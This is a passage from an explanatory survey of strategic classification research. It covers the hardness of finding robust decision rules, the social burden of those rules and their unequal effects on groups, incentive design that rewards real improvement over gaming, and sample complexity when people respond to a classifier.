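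Every cost function on a finite population is the minimum of some set of separable ones, but the set may be enormous, which can make a good rule hard to find. Hardt and colleagues show that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard when costs behave like distances, meaning that a change costs the same in both directions and an indirect change never costs less than a direct one. This holds even if the learner knows the correct decision for everyone.

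In the proof, every change to an applicant's attributes has a cost of either 1.5 or 2.5, and applicants will make only the changes that cost 1.5. Accepting one set of attributes therefore also lets in everyone who can reach it at that cost, qualified or not. The learner has to choose which sets to accept so that the right people get in, and the proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a choice of this kind. "Nearly optimal" is a strict standard, because the permitted error shrinks as the population grows. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, five percentage points of the best rule.

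A learner might settle for a rule that it can't improve by changing its decision on any single set of attributes. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even such a local optimum is PLS-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of local search problems, the hardest of which have no known efficient method. The result again holds for distance-like costs and known labels.

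A stable rule is one that a learner would keep after retraining on the attributes that applicants present in response to it. If the learner can also change applicants' costs, for instance through audits and fines, finding a stable rule is PPAD-hard, about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. The problem is still open in the ordinary case, where those costs are fixed.

Gaming can also increase the number of examples a learner needs. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a set of rules that is very easy to learn when nobody changes anything and impossible to learn when every applicant can move a short distance along a line. Each rule accepts a few isolated points, and no two rules share a point, so a single accepted example identifies the rule. Once applicants can move, many rules accept the same applicant,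 and the rules can produce every possible pattern of acceptances.

The construction encodes information in tiny offsets between the points, which no real admission rule would do. Filmus and colleagues also prove that learning remains possible if both the rules and the costs can be written as formulas using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. Such rules include linear classifiers, decision trees and common neural networks, and such costs include the usual distances.

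### A test on review spam

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 "tips" from Apontador, a Brazilian network where users review places. Half of the tips were spam. The researchers used the 15 most informative of 60 features, rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1, and set the costs by hand.

| Change | Cost per standard deviation | Features |
|---|---|---|
| lowering | 1 | tips on the place, the place's rating, emails, contact details, web addresses, phone numbers, digits |
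| raising | 1 | two sentiment scores, followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed |
| raising | 0.1 | words, distinct words, capital letters, tips posted by the user |

Most of these costs represent lost revenue, such as what a spammer loses by removing a web address from a tip. Hardt and colleagues call the exact values "rather arbitrary".

They therefore deliberately gave the algorithm the wrong costs. They added random noise to the cost weights and made the simulated users' costs depend partly on squared distance, which isn't separable. They also varied how far users would go to get a tip accepted. The algorithm did better than a linear support vector machine even when users gamed only a little and the assumed costs were substantially wrong. Mixing the support vector machine's weights into the assumed costs often worked better still. This is evidence that the costs needn't be exact,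 but the simulated errors were variations on the researchers' own guess, and real spammers' costs might not resemble it.

The squared distance was there for a reason. With purely linear costs, a saving on one attribute pays for an increase in another. Suppose two attributes cost 1 per unit each, and a rule gives them weights of 1.1 and 1. An applicant who lowers the second by 100 and raises the first by 100 pays nothing and gains 10 points. Anyone can get in this way unless the rule's weights match the costs exactly. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, call linear costs unstable for this reason. (Their explanation says that movement parallel to the cost weights is free, but the free direction is at right angles to them, as Hardt and colleagues have it.)

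Levanon and Rosenfeld's method works with any convex cost, including squared distance. During training, the program calculates how each applicant would respond to the current rule and measures the loss on the altered attributes. Because an applicant either makes the change or doesn't, the response jumps as the rule's weights vary, which would leave the program without a usable gradient. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the jump with a smooth curve, so the program can calculate how a small change in the weights would alter both the responses and the loss.

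They repeated the Apontador test with this method.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ordinary classifier, no gaming | 81% |
| ordinary classifier, with gaming | about 54% |
| Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, costs almost linear | about 69% |
| Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, more squared distance in the costs | falls to 50% |
| Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, squared distance at least 20% of the mix | about 80% |

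Since half the tips are spam, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm did much worse here than in its original test, so its tolerance for errors in the assumed costs seems to depend on how the simulation is set up. The comparison also favours the new method, which was given the exact costs, while the older algorithm had to assume linear ones.

The new method also handles nonlinear rules, provided the score is linear in the features applicants can change. In a bankruptcy prediction test, firms could alter their latest figures but not their history. A neural network trained to account for these changes was about 15 percentage points more accurate than one that wasn't.

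### What accuracy costs qualified applicants

With a cut-off of 50 books, no qualified family has to buy any. If the cut-off is 150, a qualified family with 60 books has to spend 1.80 on more books to be admitted, which leaves it only 0.20 of the benefit. The college's payoff in Hardt and colleagues' model does not include this expense.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call it the social burden:

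social burden = the average, over qualified applicants, of the lowest cost of getting in

The average includes qualified people who give up because the cost is too high. If qualified homes are spread evenly from 50 to 149 books, the burden is 0 at a cut-off of 50 books, about 0.26 at 100 and about 1.01 at 150.

Milli and colleagues prove that accuracy and burden rise together. Their main assumption is that looking more likely to deserve acceptance costs an applicant more the further they move, while looking less likely costs nothing. Every rule is then equivalent to a cut-off on that likelihood. Without gaming, the best cut-off is 50%. With gaming, the most accurate cut-off is the highest one that an applicant with a 50% chance of deserving acceptance would still find worth reaching. Raising the cut-off towards that point keeps out people who probably don't deserve acceptance, but it never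 makes getting in easier for anyone. A learner that becomes more accurate by allowing for gaming therefore always increases the burden. Raising the cut-off past that point lowers accuracy and increases the burden further.

The connection is weaker when attributes don't all fit on one scale. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) points out that a student may be able to raise a test score with coaching but can't change last year's grades or trade a worse record of activities for a higher score. Two rules can then be equally accurate while one relies on attributes that are much harder to change. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) reports large differences in burden between equally accurate models on real data. Burden tended to be highest for models of moderate accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate ones.

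The learner can use this freedom. Levanon and Rosenfeld added a penalty for social burden during training on credit-card data, and a mild penalty reduced the burden with little or no loss of accuracy. A learner with only one scale has to give up some accuracy, and Milli and colleagues suggest several situations where that makes sense:

- An aid organisation choosing whom to help after a disaster can't let false claims use up its supplies, but people in real need may find it very hard to change anything. It should choose a cut-off between the two extremes.
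- A university can drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test hardly improves its decisions.
- People take time to learn how to game a new rule, so the learner can start with the ordinary cut-off and raise it gradually.

They also argue for using a Nash equilibrium, which can have a lower cut-off than the rule that is best when the learner moves first. In the book example, suppose homes are spread evenly over the possible numbers of books. If the cut-off is 120, every family that bought books now has exactly 120. These families started with between 21 and 119 books, and 70 of those 99 starting numbers belong to qualified homes, so the college has no reason to reject them. The same is true of every cut-off from 100 to 149, so each is an equilibrium. But at 100, almost every unqualified family also gets in, so being an equilibrium is a poor reason by itself to choose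 a cut-off.

### When one group pays more

Suppose a second group of families pays 0.03 per book. Each family can buy at most 66 books for less than 2. A family in this group that has 60 books would have to spend 2.70 to reach a cut-off of 150, so it does not try, although it is as qualified as the family that spends 1.80.

A cut-off of 116 would be right for this group but too low for the first one. The learner often can't publish separate rules for different groups, particularly where the law protects those groups from discrimination, so it has to choose a single cut-off between 116 and 149.

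| Cut-off | Unqualified homes accepted (0.02 per book) | Qualified homes rejected (0.03 per book) |
|---|---|---|
| 116 books | those with 17 to 49 books | none |
| 130 books | those with 31 to 49 | those with 50 to 63 |
| 149 books | none | those with 50 to 82 |

Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The only mistakes a sensible rule makes are accepting unqualified members of the lower-cost group and rejecting qualified members of the higher-cost group. The proof covers any increasing cost function for a single attribute, and linear costs for several attributes. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help, because two families with 60 books can now have different costs, and the rule uses only the number of books.

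Each cut-off in the table misclassifies 33 starting numbers. If the groups are equally large and their starting numbers are spread evenly, the learner makes the same number of mistakes at every cut-off in the range, so its choice affects only which group benefits from them. Hu and colleagues show that this tie occurs when costs rise in a straight line. If each further step costs more than the last, the highest cut-off in the range is the most accurate but also the worst for the disadvantaged group.

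Milli and colleagues measure the difference in social burden between groups. If two groups have the same attributes but changing them costs one group κ times as much, the difference is (κ − 1) times the other group's burden, so it grows whenever the learner raises the cut-off. Burdens can also differ when costs are equal, if qualified members of one group tend to have attributes that make them look less deserving. For instance, a qualified applicant who isn't a native speaker may make grammatical errors that count as carelessness under the rule.

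They found this second pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If each extra point has a fixed cost, the difference in burden grows as the lender raises its cut-off. The scores are good evidence that the groups differ in the way the theorem requires. The data don't include the cost of raising a score, so the size of the difference in burden depends on the assumed cost.

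Paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, attributes run from 0 to 1 and acceptance is worth 1. Without a subsidy, the learner chooses a cut-off of 0.398, which accepts exactly the qualified members of the disadvantaged group. If it can offer a subsidy, it pays 44% of that group's costs and raises the cut-off to 0.546. Some qualified members of the group no longer get in. Those who still get in pay more: a member who starts at 0.35 pays 0.99 instead of 0.47. The advantaged group faces the same higher cut-off without a subsidy, so only the learner gains.

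This doesn't happen with every subsidy, and a learner can prevent it by keeping its decisions the same when it introduces one. In some of Hu and colleagues' examples, the learner and both groups would all be better off if nobody could change their attributes.

Requiring equal acceptance rates doesn't reliably help either. Keswani and Celis (2022) show in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* that two groups can have the same acceptance rate while the rejected members of one are much further from the cut-off or face a greater burden in reaching it. They train the classifier with a limit on the difference between the groups' burdens. In tests on the credit scores and a set of income data, this lowered the minority group's burden.

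Costs can also differ sharply between people who are almost identical. With a cut-off of 150, a family with 51 books spends 1.98 and gets in, while a family with 49 spends nothing and doesn't. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that every fixed cut-off creates a jump like this unless it is so low that everyone gets in. They suggest drawing the cut-off at random from a range, and use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution that keeps similar applicants' expected costs close. But applicants in their model respond after the draw, so the costs are similar only on average. Once the college announces that year's cut-off, two nearly identical families can still end up on opposite sides of the jump.

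## Decision rules that reward real improvement

If a college counts the books in applicants' homes, parents buy books that nobody reads. If it uses an exam instead, some applicants will study for it, and the college may benefit. Hardt and colleagues' model can't represent that benefit because its correct decision depends only on the attributes applicants start with. When people can improve, a learner has to account for the kind of effort each rule would encourage as well as the number of errors it would make.

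### Paying people who have several tasks

Economists had already encountered this problem in pay schemes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Both can be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

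Suppose a test measures the teaching of basic skills but nothing measures the teaching of higher-order thinking. If the teacher doesn't mind risky pay, the best bonus per unit of basic-skills teaching is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is what a little more teaching of basic skills is worth to the school, and B₂ is what a little more teaching of higher-order thinking is worth. The number d is how much teaching of higher-order thinking each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. If B₁ is 2, B₂ is 3 and d is one half, the best bonus is 0.5, but a school that overlooked the displacement would pay 2. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, d is negative and the bonus should be more than 2.

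Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus for the part of a job that is easy to measure. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous and careful about details. Suppose the job is worthless without careful work, and giving more attention to one task always means giving less to the other. Any bonus for speed then draws all the builder's attention to speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price. This result assumes that builders willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks.

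An employer can also redesign the jobs. One teacher could teach the tested skills for a bonus, while another teaches everything else for a fixed salary.

### Which effort a rule can bring about

The weights in a grading scheme work much like bonuses. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model a student with limited hours and a teacher who wants the student to spend them studying but sees only the resulting marks.

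Suppose an hour of study adds 2 exam points and 1 homework point, while an hour of copying answers adds 3 homework points. If the exam has weight E in the final grade and homework has weight H, the student gains:

study: 2E + H per hour

copying: 3H per hour

Studying is the better choice only if E is greater than H. The teacher could put all the weight on the exam, unless students can cheat on that too. The third option in the table is an hour of preparing to cheat on the exam, which adds 2.5 exam points.

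| Exam weight | Homework weight | Gain from studying | Gain from copying | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The exam now has to count for between a half and two thirds of the grade. Within that range, students choose to study because studying raises both marks, even though it is not the fastest way to raise either one. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a similar example of a review site where restaurants can pay for good reviews or for people to check in. Better food leads to more good reviews and more check-ins, so the site should give some weight to each.

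If an hour of cheating added 4 exam points, no weights would get the student to study. Half an hour of cheating and 20 minutes of copying would give the same marks as an hour of study, leaving ten minutes to raise them further. The student would therefore prefer cheating and copying under any scheme that rewards higher marks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test. For each activity the teacher wants to encourage, they find the least time in which a student could get marks at least as good by any mixture of activities. If that is less than an hour for each hour of the desired activity, no rule can bring it about. If it is a full hour, some rule can. With c exam points per hour of cheating, the condition in this example is:

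2/c + 1/3 ≥ 1

The teacher can therefore encourage study as long as cheating adds no more than 3 exam points an hour. At exactly 3, all three activities are equally rewarding under equal weights. This counts as success in the model because studying is one of the student's best responses.

### Why a weighted sum is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher marks can bring about a given division of effort, some weighted sum of the marks can too. A teacher therefore can't bring about any new divisions with a more complicated rule of this kind, such as one that gives extra credit for doing well on both parts.

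The proof uses duality, which Globerson and Roweis also used to simplify their attacker's problem. The first calculation finds the quickest substitute for an hour of study. Its dual finds the weights that make an hour of study raise the score the most, provided no activity raises it by more than 1 per hour. The time from the first calculation, in hours, always equals the maximum from the second. If cheating adds 2.5 exam points, weights of 0.36 on the exam and 0.28 on homework raise the score by 1.00 per hour for study, 0.90 for cheating and 0.84 for copying. If cheating adds 4 points, the exam weight can't exceed 0.25 and the homework weight can't exceed one third, so study raises the score by at most 0.83 per hour. This matches the 50 minutes, or 0.83 hours, that the quickest substitute took.

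The theorem also covers marks with diminishing returns. Diminishing returns affect which weights the teacher should choose, but not whether suitable weights exist. Finding the best division of effort can still be NP-hard, though it is manageable if the teacher approves of only a few activities.

The result applies to scores that people always want to raise, but an accept-or-reject decision gives them no reason to go beyond the cut-off. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, study applicants who want only to pass. They find that choosing a rule to encourage changes to one attribute is a convex problem, but choosing one to encourage changes to several generally is not.

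### Improvement depends on causes

The teacher in these examples knows that studying produces knowledge and copying doesn't, but in other cases it is less obvious which actions lead to real improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers simply tend to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without gaining any skill. The company's records may show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

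Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule produces as:

improvement = average quality after people respond − average quality before

If this is positive, they say the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise they say it encourages gaming. Because the definition uses an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if some applicants game it. A rule that nobody responds to counts as encouraging gaming, which is an odd use of the word.

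A learner can encourage real improvement even if it uses attributes that don't cause the desired quality. An exam mark is an effect of knowledge, but rewarding it still encourages study if studying is the easiest way to raise it. Choosing such a rule therefore requires knowing how hard each change is to make as well as what it causes.

Their main theorem shows that a general method for encouraging improvement could also work out the direction of cause and effect:

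1. Start with a map of which variables are directly linked, but not which causes which. Pick one link, such as the one between contributions and skill.
2. Treat skill as the quality to improve. Make changes to contributions free, and make every other change cost more than any reward.
3. Give the rule access to a copy of each person's original contributions, which nobody can afford to alter. The rule can then set each person a suitable target.
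4. Ask the method for a rule that improves skill. If contributions cause skill, such a rule exists and the method must find one. If skill causes contributions, no change to contributions can help, and the method must report failure.
5. Repeat this for every link.

The theorem assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the first raises the second on average. Observational data generally aren't enough to determine the direction of every causal link, so no method can solve every such design problem from those data alone.

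This is a demanding standard, because the method has to work for any costs and recognise every case where no decision rule can encourage improvement. A teacher with one class only needs to know whether studying teaches more than copying. Miller and colleagues accept that their theorems are "not hardness results per se", since experiments can reveal causes. They also mention evidence that employers' rewards for punctuality did not make workers more productive, so a sensible-looking guess about causes can be wrong.

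They prove a similar result about cost functions in which greater improvements always cost more, and apply it to Milli and colleagues' model of social burden. The application is less convincing because costs in that model depend on how likely people with given attributes are to deserve acceptance, which a learner can estimate from past records without knowing what causes what.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

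Some learners cannot encourage improvement and aim only for accurate decisions. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) show that such a learner should rely less on a score people can game than the best predictor would.

In their model, each person has a natural score, which the learner wants to know, and a gaming ability. The learner's estimate is w times the observed score, plus a constant. People game more when the score counts for more:

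observed score = natural score + w × gaming ability

Suppose that natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated and both have a variance of 1. With the best constant, the average squared error is:

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first part comes from giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second from differences in how much they game. If everyone gamed by the same amount, the learner could subtract that amount and lose nothing.

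| How the learner chooses w | w | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| uses the best predictor from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| retrains until w stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| allows for the effect of w on gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The learner that ignores gaming does no better than one that ignores the score. If it retrains on the gamed scores, the best predictor's weight on the score drops to 0.5. People then game less, so the next round of retraining raises the weight to 0.8. The round after that lowers it to 0.61, and it gradually settles at 0.68, which is the best weight for the data it produces.

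Lowering the weight slightly below 0.68 still reduces the error. The estimates at 0.68 were already the best possible for those data, so a small change makes them only very slightly worse, but it also reduces gaming, which makes the scores noticeably more informative. The best weight is 0.59, which cuts the error by about another 9%.

The learner then has to resist retraining. At a weight of 0.59, the best predictor from the new data would have a weight of 0.74, but using it would bring back the extra gaming. A large search engine may be able to stick to its choice. A college that competes with many others can't reduce test coaching by itself, so it gains little by ignoring useful information. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competition to make admissions less accurate.

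In the book example, the college did better by raising its cut-off, because all families had the same costs and the college could predict exactly who would reach it. Frankel and Kartik's learner can't tell a strong natural score from skilled gaming, so it reduces everyone's incentive to game.

The advice can reverse if gaming ability or effort has value. Skill at preparing for tests, for example, may help a student in later courses. In the example, if this ability makes up more than about 38% of what the learner wants to estimate, the score should get more weight than it would end up with through retraining. An employer who benefits from the extra effort also has reason to give the score more weight.

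### What changes when effort can be useful

| | Evasion models | Models of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a change | It makes the classifier less accurate. | It may improve the quality the learner wants. |
| Cost of a change | It protects the learner by discouraging attackers. | It may be effort the learner wants people to make. |
| Knowledge of the rule | Secrecy may slow attackers down. | People need to know what the rule rewards. |
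| Success | The classifier makes few costly errors. | The learner may also count how many people improve. |

The book example shows how much the last difference matters. Suppose that books did help, so that any child with 50 books at home became qualified. If the cut-off were 50, every family would reach it and every child would be qualified. If it were 149, only families that already had at least 50 books would buy enough to reach it. Both rules classify every child correctly, but the lower cut-off helps far more children at a lower cost to each family.

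Attias, Blum and colleagues point out in *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) that improvement can also make learning easier. If applicants can add up to 99 books, any cut-off from 50 to 149 is perfectly accurate, so the learner doesn't need an exact estimate. Without improvement, a learner can't normally expect to eliminate all errors from a limited number of examples.

A cut-off that is too low can lead to many wrong acceptances. If it were 45, every family with fewer books would add only enough to reach 45, and the college would accept all of them although none was qualified. Attias and colleagues therefore favour rules that accept only when the evidence is strong. In their tests on three real datasets and one artificial one, such rules often started with more errors but improved quickly as rejected applicants made changes. The tests assumed that applicants could change the underlying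 quality, so the results may not apply when applicants can also fake it. The measure of error also leaves out the effort that qualified applicants have to make and the people who would have improved under a lower cut-off.

Keeping a decision rule secret can work against a learner that wants people to improve. Efthymiou and colleagues model applicants who are unsure how a rule weighs each attribute or how the attributes affect one another. These applicants favour changes whose effects they expect to be larger and are more certain of, which may not be the changes the learner prefers.

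### When the learner doesn't know what causes what

Given Miller and colleagues' theorem, a learner has three main options: run experiments, assume that the patterns in past data will hold, or use only attributes that there is good reason to believe are causes.

An experiment might apply different rules to different groups and compare their outcomes. Attias and colleagues cite earlier work that found this helpful. Such experiments take time, though, and some people are subject to rules that turn out to be worse.

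Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, take the second option. They assume that someone who changes their attributes becomes as likely to succeed as people who already had those attributes, so the learner can estimate the effect of a change from past data. They report that with one attribute, the best cut-off lies between the ordinary cut-off and the best cut-off when quality never changes. It can be higher than both if the chance of success rises very steeply just above that range, because applicants would then raise their attribute to a level where they were almost certain to succeed.

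Their assumption provides the causal knowledge that Miller and colleagues say a learner needs. It is reasonable for job training that teaches a skill. It is less reasonable in the book example, where it would mean that a child whose parents filled the attic with unread books would do as well at school as a child who grew up with a library.

In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove that a rule using only the causes of an outcome can classify people without error if two conditions hold. People must be able to improve those causes enough to succeed whatever their hidden circumstances, and acceptance must be worth the effort. In the paper's loan example, income affects whether people repay, while education is only correlated with repayment because both depend on social background. The rule sets a high standard,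 and applicants who meet it by raising their income become able to repay. The rule remains accurate if applicants become willing to make even larger changes.

Ignoring education reduces accuracy if few applicants respond to the rule, because education still helps predict who will repay. Góis and colleagues show that dropping such attributes protects the learner against changes in the data but can discard useful information. They tested their results only on artificial data.

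### When gaming is cheaper

Even when the causes are known, gaming may take less effort than improving. People will then game a single test that gives only one score. The teacher avoided this by balancing two marks that studying raised together, which isn't possible with a single score.

Repeated tests can help, because skill lasts while gaming has to start again each time. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model a series of levels with rising standards and rewards. People who pass a test move up, people who fail move down, and those in between stay where they are. Improving by one unit has an effective long-run cost of:

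(1 − b × k) × cost of improvement

Here b is how much people value a reward one period later compared with one now, and k is the share of their skill they keep from one period to the next. If the effective cost is higher than the cost of gaming, no set of standards can encourage improvement.

Suppose improvement costs 3 per unit and gaming costs 1. If b and k are both 0.9, the effective cost of improvement is 0.57, which is less than the cost of gaming, so improving can be worthwhile. If k is instead 0.5, meaning people keep only half their skill each period, the effective cost is 1.65 and they will never choose to improve.

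The standards also have to suit the people taking the tests. If a standard is too low, people may meet it partly by gaming and rely on the next level's advantages to build their skills. If it is too high, they game or give up. Huang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a suitable sequence of standards can lead people to any chosen level through honest effort alone. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) also finds that a sequence of tests can be designed to encourage long-term improvement without outside help such as subsidies.

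### Who decides what counts as improvement

A learner may encourage changes that serve its own aims better than those of the people it judges. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "improvement" usually means improvement from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite the argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a decision.

Some real improvements may be better for the learner to reward than others. Efthymiou and colleagues give the example of a programme to reduce heart disease. Medication and a better diet can both lower cholesterol and the risk of disease, but a doctor may prefer patients to change their diet because the drugs have side effects.

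Góis and colleagues reply that the interests of learners and applicants can agree in the long run. A borrower may prefer a rule that is easy to game, but end up worse off if they get a loan and fail to repay it. A stricter rule could benefit both the borrower and the bank if it leads the borrower to raise their income first. In Milli and colleagues' model, by contrast, stricter rules never helped applicants because applicants' efforts couldn't change whether they deserved acceptance.

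The reply works only if the rule encourages something that also benefits the applicant. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's account of a child-welfare tool that uses a family's history with public services, including food stamps and public housing, to assess risk. Eubanks argues that families may avoid these services for fear of a high score. They could then appear safer to the agency while going without food or housing support that their children need.

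## Models that cover both attackers and applicants

A spammer and an unqualified loan applicant both want a decision they don't deserve and will go to some trouble to get it. A qualified applicant also wants to be approved, but in that case approval is the learner's goal too. A single model can therefore describe both attackers and applicants if it lets people differ in which decision they want.

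### Giving each person a preference

Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, describe each person by their attributes x, the correct decision y and a preference r. The preference is how much more acceptance is worth to that person than rejection, so it is negative for someone who would rather be rejected. Each person sees the rule and presents the attributes z that maximise:

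(r if the rule accepts z, otherwise 0) − the cost of changing x into z

Different settings of r give the preferences in several earlier models, if "accepted" also covers a message that a filter passes.

| Preference r | What people want | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | nothing in particular | ordinary classification |
| 20 for spammers, 0 for honest senders | delivery of spam | Dalvi and colleagues' spam game |
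| 1 for everyone | acceptance | the basic applicant model |
| 1 for people who should be rejected, −1 for people who should be accepted | the wrong decision | adversarial classification |

In practice, people can also want opposite outcomes from the same rule without anyone wanting an error. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American health officials set simple rules for who should get a test. People who could work from home or take leave often wanted a test, so they had a reason to exaggerate their symptoms. Some low-paid workers without leave avoided testing because they feared losing income, and they had a reason to hide their symptoms.

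Changes in this model never alter the correct decision, so it covers evasion and gaming but not improvement. Attias and colleagues consider it an open question whether learning with improvements has a similar connection to adversarial attacks.

### How many examples the learner needs

The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can sort in every possible way. Cut-offs on the number of books have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off accepts a home with 20 books and rejects one with 60. The higher the dimension, the more examples a learner needs before a rule's success on them reliably carries over to new people.

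Sundaram and colleagues define the strategic VC dimension in the same way, but count the decisions people get after responding to the rule. If this dimension is D, the learner can come within ε of the lowest possible error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, using at most this many examples:

C × (D + log(1/δ)) / ε²

C is a fixed constant. The proof treats the preference r as one more feature, which turns the problem into an ordinary one. The training data must therefore include everyone's preferences as well as their original attributes, and a lender may find it hard to learn how much each past applicant wanted a loan.

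If everyone's preference is equally strong, whether for or against a decision, the strategic VC dimension equals a measure that other researchers had already defined for adversarial attacks. If some people want a decision more strongly than others, it can be much larger. In a small version of Sundaram and colleagues' example, a portfolio can contain art, music, both or neither, and a college accepts only one of these four combinations. Applicant A values acceptance at 1.5 units of effort, and needs 1 unit to make a portfolio with art or 2 to make one without. Applicant B values acceptance at 2.5 units, and needs 2 to make a portfolio with music or 3 to make one without.

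| Portfolio the college accepts | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | rejected (would have to pay 2) | rejected (would have to pay 3) |
| art only | accepted (pays 1) | rejected (would have to pay 3) |
| music only | rejected (would have to pay 2) | accepted (pays 2) |
| both | accepted (pays 1) | accepted (pays 2) |

The college can produce all four patterns of decisions, so the strategic VC dimension is at least 2. If both applicants valued acceptance at 2.5, A would always get in, and if both valued it at 1.5, B never would. In either case the choice of portfolio would affect only one of them. The full construction allows any number of applicants, so its strategic dimension can be arbitrarily large while the ordinary and adversarial dimensions stay at 1. The costs are contrived, but everyone in the example wants the same decision, so the difficulty comes only from differences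 in how strongly they want it.

Hardt and colleagues' separable costs prevent this. If two people both want acceptance, the one with the higher total of credit and preference gets in whenever the other does, so no rule can accept only the person with the lower total. The same reasoning applies to two people who both want rejection, so the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 as long as everyone has some preference. But separable costs also imply that changing between any two sets of attributes is free in at least one direction. For example, if one student has 80 in maths and 95 in literature and another has those marks reversed, one of them would have to be able to imitate the other at no cost.

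Linear rules don't need such a strong assumption. If everyone has the same cost function and it measures the size of a change, the strategic VC dimension is the number of features plus one, whatever people's preferences are. Ordinary linear classifiers have the same dimension, so a filter that uses five words as features has a dimension of six with or without spammers. If each person can have a different cost function, the dimension can be infinite even with two features and identical preferences. In that case, no number of examples guarantees a good rule for every possible population.

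### When the best rule is hard to compute

Even with enough examples, a learner may have no fast way to find the best rule. Sundaram and colleagues study this for linear rules in cases where some rule classifies every training example correctly after people respond. Suppose that a change costs its length and that the rule's weight vector has length 1. Someone with preference r can then afford to raise their score by up to r. For every pair of one qualified and one unqualified person, the rule has to satisfy:

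qualified person's score − unqualified person's score > unqualified person's preference − qualified person's preference

Vectors of length exactly 1 don't form a convex set, so a program can also allow shorter vectors and stretch the answer to length 1 afterwards. Stretching widens the gap between the scores, so the condition still holds if the right-hand side is zero or more. It is zero or more if every unqualified person wants acceptance at least as much as every qualified person does. If qualified people want it more, the right-hand side is negative, and weights of zero may satisfy the condition without giving the learner any information.

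| Preferences | Everyone has the same cost function | Cost functions differ |
|---|---|---|
| unqualified people want acceptance and qualified people want rejection | fast | fast |
| every unqualified person wants acceptance at least as much as every qualified person | fast | NP-hard |
| any | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When qualified applicants badly want to be accepted, it is easier to make accurate decisions but harder to compute a decision rule. The results concern finding the rule with the fewest training errors, and Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether another learning method could be fast.

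### People who want the right answer

Some people want the classifier to be correct. For example, a shopper may edit their profile until a recommendation service predicts their taste accurately. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) include such users in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* by letting people act on private information, such as a guess at their own correct label, a mistaken impression of the rule, or a few examples of its decisions. Each person makes the change that seems best to them given the effort or expense involved, though it may not actually be best.

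In their definition, interests are aligned if some rule makes no more errors after people respond than the best rule makes when nobody changes anything. The learner then has good reason to explain its rule, because people who understand it can make more useful changes.

Standard training handles such changes badly. A support vector machine is trained to find a boundary with a wide margin between it and the nearest examples. But people who change their attributes change them only as much as they have to, so they end up right at the boundary. The margin is therefore zero under every rule that leads anyone to change, and the learner can't use it to choose between those rules.

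Levanon and Rosenfeld instead measure the margin from people's original attributes and allow for how far they would move. In their model the preferred decision is worth 2, as in the book example, so nobody moves farther than a distance of 2. Let y be +1 for people who should be accepted and −1 for everyone else, and let z be +1 for people who want acceptance and −1 for people who want rejection. The loss is:

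max(0, 1 − y × score − 2 × z × y × ‖w‖)

The table gives this loss for two people whom the rule classifies correctly by a small margin. The weight vector has length 0.5, and both people would have a loss of 0.7 if nobody could move.

| What people want | Qualified person, score 0.3 | Unqualified person, score −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| acceptance (z = 1) | 0 | 1.7 |
| the wrong decision (z = −y) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
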